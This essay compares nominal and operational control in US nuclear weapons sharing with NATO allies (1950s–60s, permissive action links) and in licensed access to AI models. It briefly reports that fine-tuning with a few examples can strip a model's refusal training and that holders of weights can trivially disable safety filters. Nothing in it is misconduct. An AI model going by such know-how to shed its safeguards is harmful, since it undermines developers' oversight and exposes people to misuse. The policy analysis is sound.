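# Nominal and operational control in nuclear sharing and in licensed access to AI models

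## What it means to own, hold and control a shared weapon or model

In nuclear sharing, a nuclear-armed state stations some of its weapons on an ally's territory, and the ally's forces train to deliver them in a war. The United States has done this with other members of NATO since the 1950s. *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law* (Colangelo, 2025) cites an estimate of about 100 American bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey as of 2024. The United States owns the bombs and has custody of them.

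AI companies now do something loosely similar with their models. A developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic signs a contract that allows another organisation, the licensed partner, to host, run, adapt or resell a model. The partner may be a cloud company, a bank or a defence ministry. The developer still owns the model and attaches a usage policy, a set of contract terms that rule out certain purposes.

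In both arrangements, a document names one party as the owner while another party has the weapon or model on its airfield or servers. Such documents can mislead readers about who has control. American congressional inspectors found in 1960 that custody of some shared weapons was partly fictional, and from 1962 the US government ordered coded locks for them. This history suggests that a partner's control should be judged by who can operate the weapon rather than by who owns it on paper. It is less obvious that the same rule holds for AI models, because people can copy a model file and several companies may each control a different part of the model.

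### Title, custody and control

Suppose a landlord keeps a locked safe in a tenant's flat and has told nobody the code. The landlord owns the safe because he has legal title to it. The tenant has agreed to look after it and so has custody, which is responsibility for physically holding and guarding a thing. Ownership and custody don't determine who has operational control, which is the practical ability to make a thing do something or to prevent it. The tenant cannot open the safe without the code, and the landlord cannot reach it unless the tenant opens the front door. If the tenant finds the code on a slip of paper, the tenant can open the safe alone, even though ownership and custody have not changed.

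Formal (or nominal) possession means being named in a law or contract as owner or custodian, whatever one can do in practice. Custody is therefore only nominal when someone other than the named custodian actually holds the weapon or model. A State Department memorandum of February 1961 pointed to this gap in the American agreements with NATO allies. Custody was a US responsibility, but the agreements, it noted, "neither expressly define nor imply" how the United States was to exercise control.

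*Nervous Allies and Trump* (Betts, 2025), an article on what NATO's experience means for allies such as South Korea, distinguishes positive from negative control. Positive control is the assured ability to fire a weapon promptly once someone has decided to, and negative control is the ability to block a firing, whether accidental, unauthorised or deliberate. Betts adds that military usage of the two terms has varied. Before the slip of paper turned up, landlord and tenant each had negative control over the safe, and neither had positive control alone. Afterwards the tenant had positive control and the landlord no longer had a veto. Betts concludes that if one side in an alliance can fire on its own, the other cannot stop it. An alliance that wants its weapons ready at a moment's notice has to give up some assurance that nobody will use them wrongly.

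Under a dual key, two governments must act before a weapon can go off. Colangelo relies on a description by the legal scholar Mika Hayashi, in which the United States always keeps one key and the host country's key amounts to a veto over launches from its own soil. Whether a veto counts as control matters legally because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons and, separately, the transfer of control over them. The United States held in 1967 that deployment on allied territory transferred neither, at least until a decision to go to war, when the treaty would no longer apply. Colangelo finds this weak as a reading of the ordinary words. A veto looks like some degree of control, and an allied pilot who releases the bomb seems to have much more. He still concludes that the arrangements are legal, mainly because Soviet negotiators knew the American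 reading and let it stand. That settles what "control" means in the treaty, but not what the pilot could do in practice.

### Weights, and what it takes to run or change a model

A trained language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Running the model is called inference. A computer loads the weights into the memory of its chips, converts the user's text into numbers, and combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications to get a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights do not change during inference. Anyone with a usable copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's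 help or knowledge, although *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out that ordinary personal hardware is unlikely to cope with the largest models.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, based a theory of AI deployment on the fact that a model file is both a tool and information that people can inspect, copy and pass on. A developer can lend out the tool and keep the information, much as a keycard lets a visitor into certain rooms of a building. Sharing part of the information is a poor substitute. For example, Microsoft published its chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code for producing text, because its makers worried about offensive output. Users could get no output from the model unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane also notes that a developer who has shared information cannot take it back. Returning a model file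 therefore differs from returning a bomb, because the partner may have kept a copy.

Fine-tuning is further training that produces a new version of a model with changed behavior. Someone prepares example prompts with the desired answers. The training software then repeatedly measures how far the model's output is from those answers and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. A law firm might use this to teach a model its drafting style. The same procedure can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues, who did this through OpenAI's hosted service with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20.

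That reluctance comes from refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. It is part of the weights, so it goes wherever they go. The safety stack, by contrast, is a set of classifiers, filters and monitoring programs that run around the model. Two Anthropic products of June 2026 show how much can depend on it. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Fable has additional safeguards. AWS (Amazon's cloud business) told its customers that, at launch, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered harmful prompts to Fable about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos did not have those limits, and only a small group of vetted customers could use it.

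A customer who fine-tunes a model on the developer's computers may weaken its refusals, but the developer's filters stay in place because the customer has no access to the machines they run on. A partner with the weights can run the model without the filters. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that anyone in that position can disable them "trivially".

### Five forms of licensed access

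Operational control over a model involves four powers: to run it, change it, observe its use and stop it. Running and changing it are positive control, and stopping it is negative control. Observation is not control in itself, but a developer who cannot see how people use a model will rarely know when to stop it. The table shows who normally holds each power under each form of access, starting with the form that hands over the least control.

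| Form of access | Run | Change | Observe | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Developer, at the customer's request | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Developer, at the customer's request | Customer, within the developer's limits | Developer | Developer |
| Hosting by a cloud partner | Cloud partner, at the customer's request | Developer supplies new versions; customers may tune private copies | Cloud partner; developer only by agreement | Cloud partner; developer through the cloud partner |
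| Sealed weights on the customer's premises | Customer | Developer, while the seal holds | Customer; developer only through a network connection | Customer; developer only if the system needs something it can withhold |
| Plain weights under licence | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner; developer can only go to court |

When a developer hosts a model, it keeps nearly all control over it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. *OML* (2024) notes that owners of hosted models can also filter customers' inputs, alter the outputs or replace the model without asking. Hosted fine-tuning gives the customer some power to change the model, but the developer can still shut it off. OpenAI retires customers' fine-tuned models together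 with the base models they are built on, and from 6 January 2027 its existing customers will no longer be able to start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs.

The table simplifies most where a cloud partner hosts the model, because this brings in a third party. Sometimes the developer only rents machines and runs its own software on hardware that somebody else owns, a situation that *CloakLM* (2026) examines. In other cases the cloud company operates the model itself. AWS does this with Amazon Bedrock, a service through which it sells access to several developers' models. AWS puts each developer's models in accounts that the developers cannot access, according to its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. When a customer fine-tunes a model there, AWS creates a private copy for that customer, as its *Design AI responsibly with built-in safety and guardrails* explains.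 AWS also looks for breaches of its own rules and the developers', and reserves the right to suspend offending customers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

The power to observe can pass from one party to another while the owner and the hardware stay the same. Model developers had never seen what customers typed into their models on Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. By November, according to AWS's *Data retention* guide, AWS instead kept the data for up to 30 days, did any human review itself and sent nothing to Anthropic.

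On 12 June 2026, the same month as the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling them for every customer, and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). For Bedrock, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access, according to InfoQ. Customers of Anthropic's own platforms got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The government neither owned nor ran the models, but for almost three weeks it had effective negative control, the power to stop their use, because it had legal authority over a company that could disable them and obeyed. The same order would have done little to stop a foreign company from using unencrypted weights already on its disks.

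Sealed weights are an attempt to put a model on a customer's premises without giving the customer the model. In ordinary use, the weights sit unencrypted in a computer's memory, where an administrator with enough privileges can read them. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep them encrypted to everyone outside a protected part of the chip. The operator can then run the workload but cannot read or alter it, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced a product of this kind, which runs Google's Gemini models on machines in customers' data centres, either connected to Google or "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks). Dell, which supplies servers for it, says the models are encrypted from system memory through to the memory of the graphics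 chips.

A coded lock on a warhead and a seal on an AI model restrict different things. The warhead does not work until somebody enters the code, whereas the sealed model works normally and the seal only prevents the customer from copying or altering it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes developers in this arrangement as running models on hardware they do not own while keeping control over the weights. That is accurate, but controlling the weights does not let the developer control what the customer asks the model to do, and on an air-gapped machine the developer cannot see the questions.

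### What the distinction should predict

Operational control, as opposed to formal possession, is the ability to do things, so it is true by definition that whoever has it can do them. Knowing who has it helps an observer predict what a partner can do only if the observer can work this out before anything goes wrong, from plain facts about the arrangement: who has a copy of the weights, whose computers run them, who keeps the decryption keys, where the filters run and who receives the logs.

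The prediction succeeds if those facts are an accurate guide to what partners can do, and a better one than the contract. What partners can get a model to do should then vary with their access, even under the same usage policy, and should not vary with the policy when access is the same. The prediction fails if customers with hosted access regularly redirect models when the table implies they cannot, or if holders of plain weights can do little without the developer's updates and engineers.

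Contracts, courts or the fear of losing access to the next model may restrain a partner that has every technical means to break the rules. This would not strictly refute the prediction, which concerns ability rather than intent. But a developer drafting a licence wants to know what partners will do, and the prediction would be a poor guide to that if partners seldom used their abilities. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over usage terms, which reached the courts in 2026, bears directly on this.

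"The partner" also includes different actors who might misuse a weapon or model. The congressional investigators of the NATO stockpile, quoted by Betts, worried about three kinds of takeover: by one "psychotic" individual in the host country's forces, by a group during a "colonels' revolution", and by the host government itself in a period of extreme tension. The last is misuse by the partner as an organisation. For an AI model, this would mean a company's or ministry's leadership deciding to use it for something the contract forbids. The other two are misuse by insiders, who may be breaking their own employer's rules as well as the developer's. A contract can help restrain the organisation, which signed it and has something to lose, but it restrains insiders only as far as the partner polices its own staff.

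*LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists separate dangers to models on other companies' clouds, including rogue administrators who can read a machine's memory, hostile customers on the same physical server, and theft of the weights. What a thief can do depends on what was stolen. Someone with a stolen password to a hosted model can run it until the developer or the cloud partner closes the account. A thief who copies unencrypted weights belongs in the bottom row of the table, and the developer doesn't even have a contract with the thief to enforce.

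## Sharing under Eisenhower and the inspection of 1960

The first American dispute over custody was domestic. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), developed, built and kept the country's nuclear weapons, and the armed forces could have them only on the president's order. Officers complained that they could not promise to use a weapon at short notice when they had never stored or repaired one. Over the next decade or so, the armed forces gained custody of most of the weapons. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, the United States had around 1,000 bombs, and the AEC held all but a few dozen. When he left in 1961, it had some 18,000, and an AEC paper that circulated in the White House that spring with Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* put the commission's share at less than 10 per cent.

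According to the same paper, an agreement of June 1956 let the AEC name military officers as its "custodians" and let crews load complete weapons onto aircraft. A bomb could therefore be in civilian custody while an officer looked after it on an air base. James Ramey ran the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw these arrangements. In his 1960 paper *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, he wrote that "fictions" about custody had grown up between the AEC and the Pentagon, and he asked whether the government was now applying them to foreign countries too.

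### What Congress allowed

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 slightly relaxed the 1946 Act's exclusion of allies by letting the Defense Department give them classified information they needed for planning, training and defence against nuclear attack. But Section 92 made it unlawful for any person to transfer or possess a nuclear weapon, and the Act's definition of a person included foreign governments. A military agreement with an ally also had to be submitted to the Joint Committee, a panel of nine senators and nine representatives, 30 days before it could take effect.

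In 1958 Eisenhower asked Congress to loosen the limits on nuclear sharing, and Congress agreed in part. He could now transfer the non-nuclear parts of weapons. He could also supply design information and nuclear material to countries that had already made "substantial progress" on weapons of their own, which in practice meant Britain. The committee's staff called this a "do-it-yourself kit". He still could not transfer finished weapons. When a colleague asked Representative Craig Hosmer on the House floor whether the new agreements could allow it, Hosmer answered, "No finished weapons whatsoever." Congress also lengthened the waiting period to 60 days and gave itself the power to veto an agreement within that time.

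Defense officials had promised in testimony on the amendment that American forces would keep the nuclear components of a weapon apart from the aircraft or missile meant to carry it. The committee relied on this promise when it recommended the bill, and two years later accused the Pentagon of breaking it.

Congress had legislated about possession, control, use and transfer, but the word "custody" did not appear in the Act. The *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret account by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), credits the word's first use in this setting to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in December 1957. Much of the later quarrel was about whether an ally could possess a weapon that was in American custody.

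### The NATO stockpile

American warheads first reached Europe in September 1954, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, showing that its rockets would soon be able to hit American cities. This gave Europeans good reason to doubt that an American president would risk those cities for theirs, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) explains. That December in Paris, NATO's heads of government decided to hold stocks of nuclear warheads in Europe and to put intermediate-range missiles at the disposal of the alliance's supreme commander, as NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1957) records.

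At that meeting, Dulles said the warheads would stay in American custody until hostilities began, when the United States would release them to the supreme commander for use by the allied forces. NATO's military headquarters defined custody as control of access tight enough that anyone without authorisation would need "an act of force" to get a weapon or information about it. Nobody specified how much force, so either a vault or a single sentry would meet the definition.

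The host country built the storage sites and guarded them against enemy troops and saboteurs, while an American detachment had custody of the weapons inside. The soldiers on the perimeter therefore served the government that American custody was supposed to exclude.

Each ally then signed its own stockpile agreement. The State Department memorandum of February 1961 conceded that these agreements did not explain how American control would work, and quoted typical wording. The West German agreement stated that custody "will be the responsibility of the United States", which would assign personnel for it. Another clause began "When the weapons are released by appropriate authority" and left the procedures to the supreme commander. It did not commit the United States to release any weapons at any particular time.

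The armed services of the two countries settled the practical details in lower-level documents, which covered barracks, access roads and the sequence of steps from store to target. There was precedent for leaving such matters to officers. In 1947 the heads of the British and American air forces had started building storage sites in Britain on the basis of a conversation, and Winston Churchill later gave his approval orally too. American diplomats did not insist on seeing the technical papers before concluding a stockpile agreement, so they could assure others that the United States had custody of the weapons without knowing who was physically next to them.

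### Who could fire what

The Pentagon did have a strong form of custody available. For the short-range Honest John and Corporal rockets that allied armies operated in Europe, American troops normally stored the warheads separately. In an alert, the American commander could order the warheads and rockets put together, but the custodian held back either the nuclear capsule or the arming plug, a small part without which the warhead could not explode, until he had received and checked the order to fire. For Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile that had to stand ready on its launcher, the Americans kept the arming plug and the igniters for the rocket motor and also controlled the firing console, so an ally who overran one of these batteries would have captured a weapon that did not work.

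Faster systems left no time for this. The Thor was an intermediate-range missile that the United States supplied to Britain under an agreement of 22 February 1958, which required the two governments to decide jointly on its use. Warheads reached England that October, and in 1959 crews began fitting them to the missiles. The Royal Air Force ran the sites, but an American officer had custody of the warhead and one key to the launch panel. A British officer had the other key, and both officers had to turn their keys to launch the missile. The Pentagon argued that it could not sensibly store a vital part of the warhead separately, because refitting it would take too long and might make the missile less safe. Several earlier steps in the countdown also needed the American detachment, but at the moment of launch American control depended only on the agreement between the governments and the American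 officer's key.

In 1959 a visiting congressman found a British officer at a Thor site who had both keys, according to an account that Betts cites, and the Defense Department was "indifferent" when it heard. The two-key system was not working at that site that day, though the officer might still have needed American help earlier in the countdown. The government advertised this system as the safeguard, and an American news magazine published photographs of it in February 1960, while the Pentagon still classified the arrangement as secret.

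The Jupiter, a similar missile, went to Italy and was on its way to Turkey. Italian and Turkish crews were to operate it, again with an American officer who guarded the warhead and held one of two keys. The Pentagon history describes American custody of such missiles as hanging "by the thin thread" of one key. Members of Congress's Joint Committee worried about the Jupiter's setting because they thought Italian politics unstable and the bases easy to attack, even with rifles. Ramey suggested that an international NATO force share custody with the Americans. The host country would then have neither the means nor the motive to seize the American key in a coup.

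Aircraft had no second key. General Lauris Norstad, an American, was both NATO's supreme commander and the commander of US forces in Europe. In January 1960 he decided to put NATO's nuclear strike forces on quick reaction alert, and the new procedures were in force by July. In each squadron of the allies he considered capable, two fighter-bombers, typically F-84Fs or F-100s, stood ready to leave within 15 minutes with American bombs already attached. Norstad's orders required an American custodian to keep control of the weapons until their release. According to Betts, the custodian on the airfield was a single American enlisted man for every plane or two, with unclear or impractical instructions for dealing with an unauthorised take-off. At one German base, the investigators from Congress found German pilots sitting in the cockpits.

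The fourth arrangement never went into service. The Eisenhower administration wanted to provide Britain's Lightning interceptors with the Genie, a nuclear rocket that fighters could fire at enemy bombers. The rocket came as one sealed unit, so a custodian could not hold back the nuclear part, and the plan was to mount it on British planes in peacetime. The planes could take off if British commanders declared maximum readiness and the American commander in Europe confirmed it. Before firing at an intruder, a pilot would have to wait until his superiors had identified it as hostile under agreed rules and the American commander, or one of his chief subordinates, had confirmed the identification. If the pilot landed with the rocket unused, custody would revert to the United States. The two air forces were to settle later how Americans would keep custody of a rocket mounted on a parked British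 plane.

Once such a plane took off, its pilot would be under orders to wait, but no American could make him. Representative Chet Holifield, who chaired a hearing on the plan on 2 February 1960, accepted that custody on the ground was nearly as good as a soldier guarding a bunker. But he said that the United States gave up possession once "the wheels are up", and he had no doubt that the president lacked the power to allow this. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, went further, thinking that the United States lost exclusive custody as soon as anyone attached its weapon to an ally's aircraft or missile. The committee had the programme put on hold, and funding for it ran out that summer.

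The government's position was that the United States had custody in all these cases, but what an ally could have done in a crisis differed considerably. An ally that wanted to use an Honest John warhead would have needed a part that an American had locked away or was carrying. For a Thor, it would have needed an American's key and probably his help. For the bomb on an alert F-84F, it would have had to get past one soldier. These differences were clear from a visit to the sites but not from the stockpile agreements, which supports the idea that operational control is the better guide to what a partner is able to do. The support is limited because no ally is known to have tried to take a weapon, so the ranking rests on how the sites were laid out. The cases also leave open how far an agreement can restrain a partner when almost nothing else does, as when an AI developer's only limit on a customer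 is a contract.

Betts regards the late 1950s as the closest any country has come to giving its allies positive control of its weapons. The United States could not be sure of stopping its allies from using them, though it also had its own bombers and submarines, which the allies could not stop it from using.

### The inspection

In November and December 1960, the Joint Committee sent a subcommittee to inspect 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Holifield led the group, which included Senator Wallace Bennett and Representatives Hosmer, Wayne Aspinall and Jack Westland. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. He later recalled asking the young American guarding loaded German aircraft whether he would shoot at the pilot or the bomb if a pilot tried to take off, and learning that nobody had ever told the guard what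 to do.

In February 1961 Holifield sent the new president, John F. Kennedy, his report, which called the system of custody "fictional" and warned of unauthorised use and accidental explosions. The subcommittee doubted that the alert aircraft and missiles were legal under Section 92, and wrote that they were certainly contrary to what the Pentagon had told Congress in 1958 about keeping warheads separate. It also objected that nobody had told the committee about Norstad's decision of January 1960, which had put complete American weapons on allied planes, although the Act required the Defense Department to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

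The committee's members already expected to find loose control when they left for Europe. Anderson had written to the Secretary of State about custody "fictions" in May 1960. An outline for a staff study, dated 15 November 1960 and in the same file as Ramey's paper, lists "current fictional custody arrangements" as one of several options for the future. This expectation is a reason to read the members' adjectives with some care, but it matters less for the physical details, such as one sentry between a pilot and a bomb, which the administration did not dispute.

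The 1954 and 1958 laws regulated the flow of classified information in detail, and the formal agreements made under them were largely about information. Yet the subcommittee learned that hardly any of this information reached the foreign crews who would handle the weapons, even where the United States had passed it to their governments. Of the weapons systems the subcommittee looked at, only fighter-bombers were thought to need one of these formal agreements, and only for the last two weeks of training. Congress reviewed the agreements on information carefully, but it never saw the ones under which the bombs themselves came in.

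The subcommittee recommended, among other things, that at least two American guards travel with every weapon in transit, that American units have their own vehicles for evacuating warheads in an emergency, and that all weapons in NATO Europe have a permissive action link, the coded lock that Kennedy's government went on to order. For the longer term, it set out six ways of arranging possession:

1. The United States keeps complete possession and custody of everything.
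2. The United States goes back to the promise of 1958 and holds the warhead, or its nuclear component, apart from the missile or aircraft.
3. The existing "fictional" arrangements continue, with some joint possession between the United States and the host country.
4. The United States and NATO as a body openly share possession, through multinational task forces.
5. The United States transfers the weapons, or control of them, to an independent NATO force.
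6. The United States transfers weapons to individual countries, on different terms for each.

The list is broader than one might expect from people who had just been alarmed by conditions at a German airfield. The committee wanted a decision, with Congress taking part in it. The subcommittee wrote that if the government meant to go on sharing actual possession of the weapons, it should ask for a change in the law and defend it at hearings. Besides wanting tighter control, the members feared that allied troops on the border might be overrun by an enemy with conventional weapons while waiting for permission to fire their nuclear ones, and that the alliance could get in the way if the United States wanted to use nuclear weapons by itself.

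### How the government answered

By the time of the inspection, the executive branch had been defending itself for a year, mostly over the Genie. Its main reply was that custody depended on authorisation and control, not on who was physically closest to the weapon. For the two-key missiles, the Defense Department granted that control over the missile was joint, as the agreements intended. But it maintained that the United States still had full possession of the warhead, since no launch could happen without the American custodian. This argument treats a veto over the launch as full possession of the warhead. The British officer's key was also a veto, so by the same reasoning Britain had full possession of the same warhead.

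Government lawyers also argued that even if putting a Genie on a British plane did count as a transfer, it would take place only in the face of hostilities, when the president could order it as commander-in-chief. A committee staff memorandum of January 1960 answered that the arming would take place in peacetime. It cited the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. In this case, Congress had laid down a way to arm the British, the do-it-yourself kit, and the administration was proposing to use another. The memorandum acknowledged that this was not "an open and shut case either way".

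Congress offered a legal remedy in an amendment to Section 92 that Ramey drafted in June 1960. It required Americans to have "sole and exclusive possession" of any weapon abroad, but let the president authorise joint possession with British forces, or with multinational NATO forces, subject to the 60-day review. He could also transfer weapons outright once war had broken out, or after publicly declaring that hostilities appeared imminent and a national emergency existed. The amendment would have legalised the British Thors. The Jupiters would have needed someone from a multinational NATO force at the second key instead of an Italian or a Turk, and a German squadron with loaded bombs would have had no legal basis.

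The administration rejected the idea in a letter of 28 December 1960, just after Holifield's group had finished its tour. William Macomber of the State Department told the committee that legislation for joint possession was undesirable because it would limit American freedom of action. A statute would indeed have done so, by forcing the government to say which allies could be trusted with what and by giving Congress a veto. As long as custody stayed undefined, the president could let allied squadrons train as though weapons had been shared while telling Congress that none had been.

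The vagueness caused problems within the government too. In March 1960 the State Department assured the Soviet Union in writing that "the custody of atomic warheads remains exclusively with the United States". It asked the Pentagon only afterwards how custody worked in practice. That summer it sent an official to look at some sites, and he got as far as Paris before Norstad objected to the inspection. The Pentagon supplied a book of general regulations towards the end of the year and the technical agreements on 30 January 1961, after the congressmen had already seen the arrangements in person. In the memorandum it wrote a month later to prepare officials for a hearing, the State Department admitted that it had never endorsed the arrangements because it had not known what they were. It added that once a warhead was on its missile or aircraft, nobody could judge an arrangement properly "without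 seeing the actual setup".

### What Eisenhower intended

Holifield's subcommittee treated the loose controls as a failure of supervision. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), argued that they were closer to deliberate policy. On his account, which Betts accepts, Eisenhower wanted the Europeans to eventually take over the main burden of their own defence, and saw that they could not do so without nuclear weapons they could actually use. He meant to give them effective control, with the United States keeping what he called "titular possession only". Because the law prevented him from saying so, the word "custody" had to be interpreted loosely.

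Eisenhower nearly said it in public anyway. On 3 February 1960, the morning after Holifield's closed hearing on the Genie, a New York newspaper ran a well-informed story about it. At that day's press conference, a reporter asked whether the United States should transfer nuclear weapons to its allies, and Eisenhower replied that it should not deny them what a potential enemy already had. That afternoon, Anderson said in a statement that Congress had "a right to assume" that no presidential programme would put weapons beyond American custody unless the law changed first.

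Policy papers from these years show that such thinking went beyond one remark. A directive that Eisenhower approved in July 1958 called for the government to consider a NATO authority that would hold custody of nuclear weapons and control their use, according to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published archives. A second directive, in August 1959, first said that the United States should discourage new nuclear powers. If that failed, and the president judged it to be in the national interest, the United States should help selected allies with information, materials or weapons, "under arrangements for control of weapons to be determined". Another motive was financial, because well-armed allies might allow the United States to bring troops home and escape the cost of a near-permanent garrison, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out. In 1960 officials considered a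 force of 300 Polaris missiles under the control of NATO's council.

One objection to Trachtenberg is that the law did constrain nuclear sharing. New Paradigms Forum's *NATO, “Nuclear Sharing,” and the “INF Analogy”*, which defends the legality of NATO's arrangements, holds that no transfer ever took place, because the weapons stayed "under American lock and key" and everyone expected them to remain there in all but the most extreme circumstances. This fairly describes the official position and the handling of a stored Honest John warhead. It fits the alert aircraft badly, since on Betts's account no lock or key was involved. The legal limits still mattered, because they gave the committee the standing to hold up the Genie, which never entered British service.

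Another explanation is military readiness. NATO's strategy from 1956 assumed the use of nuclear weapons from the start of a war, and the Pentagon reasoned that allied forces with the same job as American ones needed to be about as quick. The Pentagon's rule was that the custodian should remove an essential part of the weapon whenever he could do so "without gross violation of the principle of military readiness". This was possible for Honest John but apparently not for an aircraft on 15 minutes' notice. Betts follows Trachtenberg on Eisenhower's aims but attributes the state of the alert airfields to "purely operational concerns". If readiness was the reason, control should have been loosest where the reaction time was shortest, and it mostly was.

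A third possibility is that nobody decided. The Pentagon history finds "a decided lack of overall written policy guidance" from the executive branch, and without it the services "proceeded to go their sometimes separate ways". Norstad and the Joint Chiefs of Staff let several of the disputed arrangements go ahead without specific approval from the Secretary of Defense, because they considered them consistent with the policy the United States had announced at the NATO meeting of December 1957. The 1958 directive on a NATO authority led to plans for a study group, but the State Department's historians found no sign that the group had ever met. In August 1959 the planners who should have known about it were "unaware of any current planning on this subject". This inactivity suggests that the government had no settled plan to hand over control.

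French policy is particularly hard for Trachtenberg to explain. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on nuclear sharing in 1960, France refused the stockpile plan and would not allow American nuclear weapons for any forces on its soil unless it had primary control of them. If the United States was really offering its allies control in all but name, the French turned down most of what they wanted. Perhaps they did not know what was on offer. Betts finds no indication that the situation on the airfields eased European doubts about American promises, because so few people outside the professional military knew of it. Or perhaps the French understood it well enough and thought they could not base a defence policy on a weapon they could get only by overpowering an American. A defender of Trachtenberg can answer that Eisenhower could hardly advertise an arrangement that Congress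 would have stopped. Even so, sharing was meant in large part to reassure the allies, and they could not be reassured by control they did not know they had.

In the summer of 1960 Eisenhower asked his officials to settle a policy on nuclear sharing before he left office. The State Department, the Pentagon and the AEC studied the question, and the National Security Council discussed it several times between August and December. France was the main obstacle, since whatever Washington gave the French would set a precedent for everyone else, and Eisenhower's term ended without a decision. There is good evidence that he wanted the allies to have more control, but much weaker evidence that this is why the bombs were on German aircraft. Norstad put them there to maintain a 15-minute alert. He also shared the president's hope of making NATO a nuclear power in its own right, and may have seen little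 reason to worry about what a German pilot could do with a bomb.

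## Locks on shared nuclear weapons, 1962 to today

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, allied forces in Europe had about 500 American warheads assigned to them. He largely stopped adding to that number while his officials studied custody. In August, during the Berlin crisis, he asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, for urgent measures to strengthen control. According to *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum to Kennedy from that autumn, a military task force recommended better custodial procedures for the allied units and priority for the "permissive link", a combination lock that McNamara had already ordered. Someone had to open the lock before the warhead could fire, and the American custodian would learn the combination only when his superiors authorised firing. The task force also worried that NATO's headquarters and communications were so vulnerable that an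 enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorise their use.

The United States sent its allies more warheads before it sent any locks. In April 1962 the Pentagon asked to send about 1,000 more, mostly for battlefield use and air defence, and Kennedy agreed. The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records how McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, explained the decision to Holifield's committee on 1 May. He said the United States had sold its allies aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear weapons, so it now had to supply the warheads, and he conceded that it had done this in the wrong order. By July the allied forces would have some 1,580 warheads. Kennedy ordered the first locks to be fitted to the Jupiter missiles, and for the time being he withheld the bombs meant for Turkish strike aircraft.

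At the same briefing, a committee staff member asked whether the government would make public how custody worked on the alert aircraft. Officials already claimed American custody of the bombs on those aircraft, but they answered that detailed publicity would be undesirable, at least until the permissive link had made that custody "more effective".

### What a lock was for

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, reviewed the available hardware in a memorandum of 29 May 1962. Kennedy attached it to his order of 6 June, National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), and both papers appear in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner thought that the government had to decide what it wanted a lock to achieve. He listed four possible objectives, in order of increasing technical difficulty:

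1. Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a period of high tension or in combat.
4. Make sure that a weapon would not work if an organised group or a foreign power seized it by force.

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards already dealt at least partly with the deranged individual, and that the new locks would add "probably decisive" protection. He was also sure that the locks would deter troops from unauthorised use in a crisis, which is a weaker claim than saying they would prevent it. The locks could not fully stop a group from using a captured weapon, because the group might find a way round them. The weapon would also need a mechanism to destroy it if anyone tried, and that required further development.

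He did not address the legal objective, which he considered beyond the scope of his review. A lock on a bomb under a German aircraft limits what the pilot can do with the bomb but does not move it, so the locks did not resolve the committee's old complaint about possession. Holifield repeated that complaint at a closed hearing in September 1962, after Kennedy had ordered the locks.

The Atomic Energy Commission recommended an electromechanical lock for aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles. The lock kept the weapon from working until it received a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so for the time being technicians would fit a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Custodians would keep the plugs for those bombs in self-destructing safes, along with the plugs for short-range weapons such as Honest John, Nike Hercules and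 the eight-inch artillery shell. The Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon that infantry would fire from near the front line, was perhaps the weapon an enemy was most likely to overrun, but Wiesner had nothing to offer for it, so it would have no lock.

### Kennedy's choice

Wiesner gave Kennedy five options for a crash programme, with the commission's estimates of cost and completion date.

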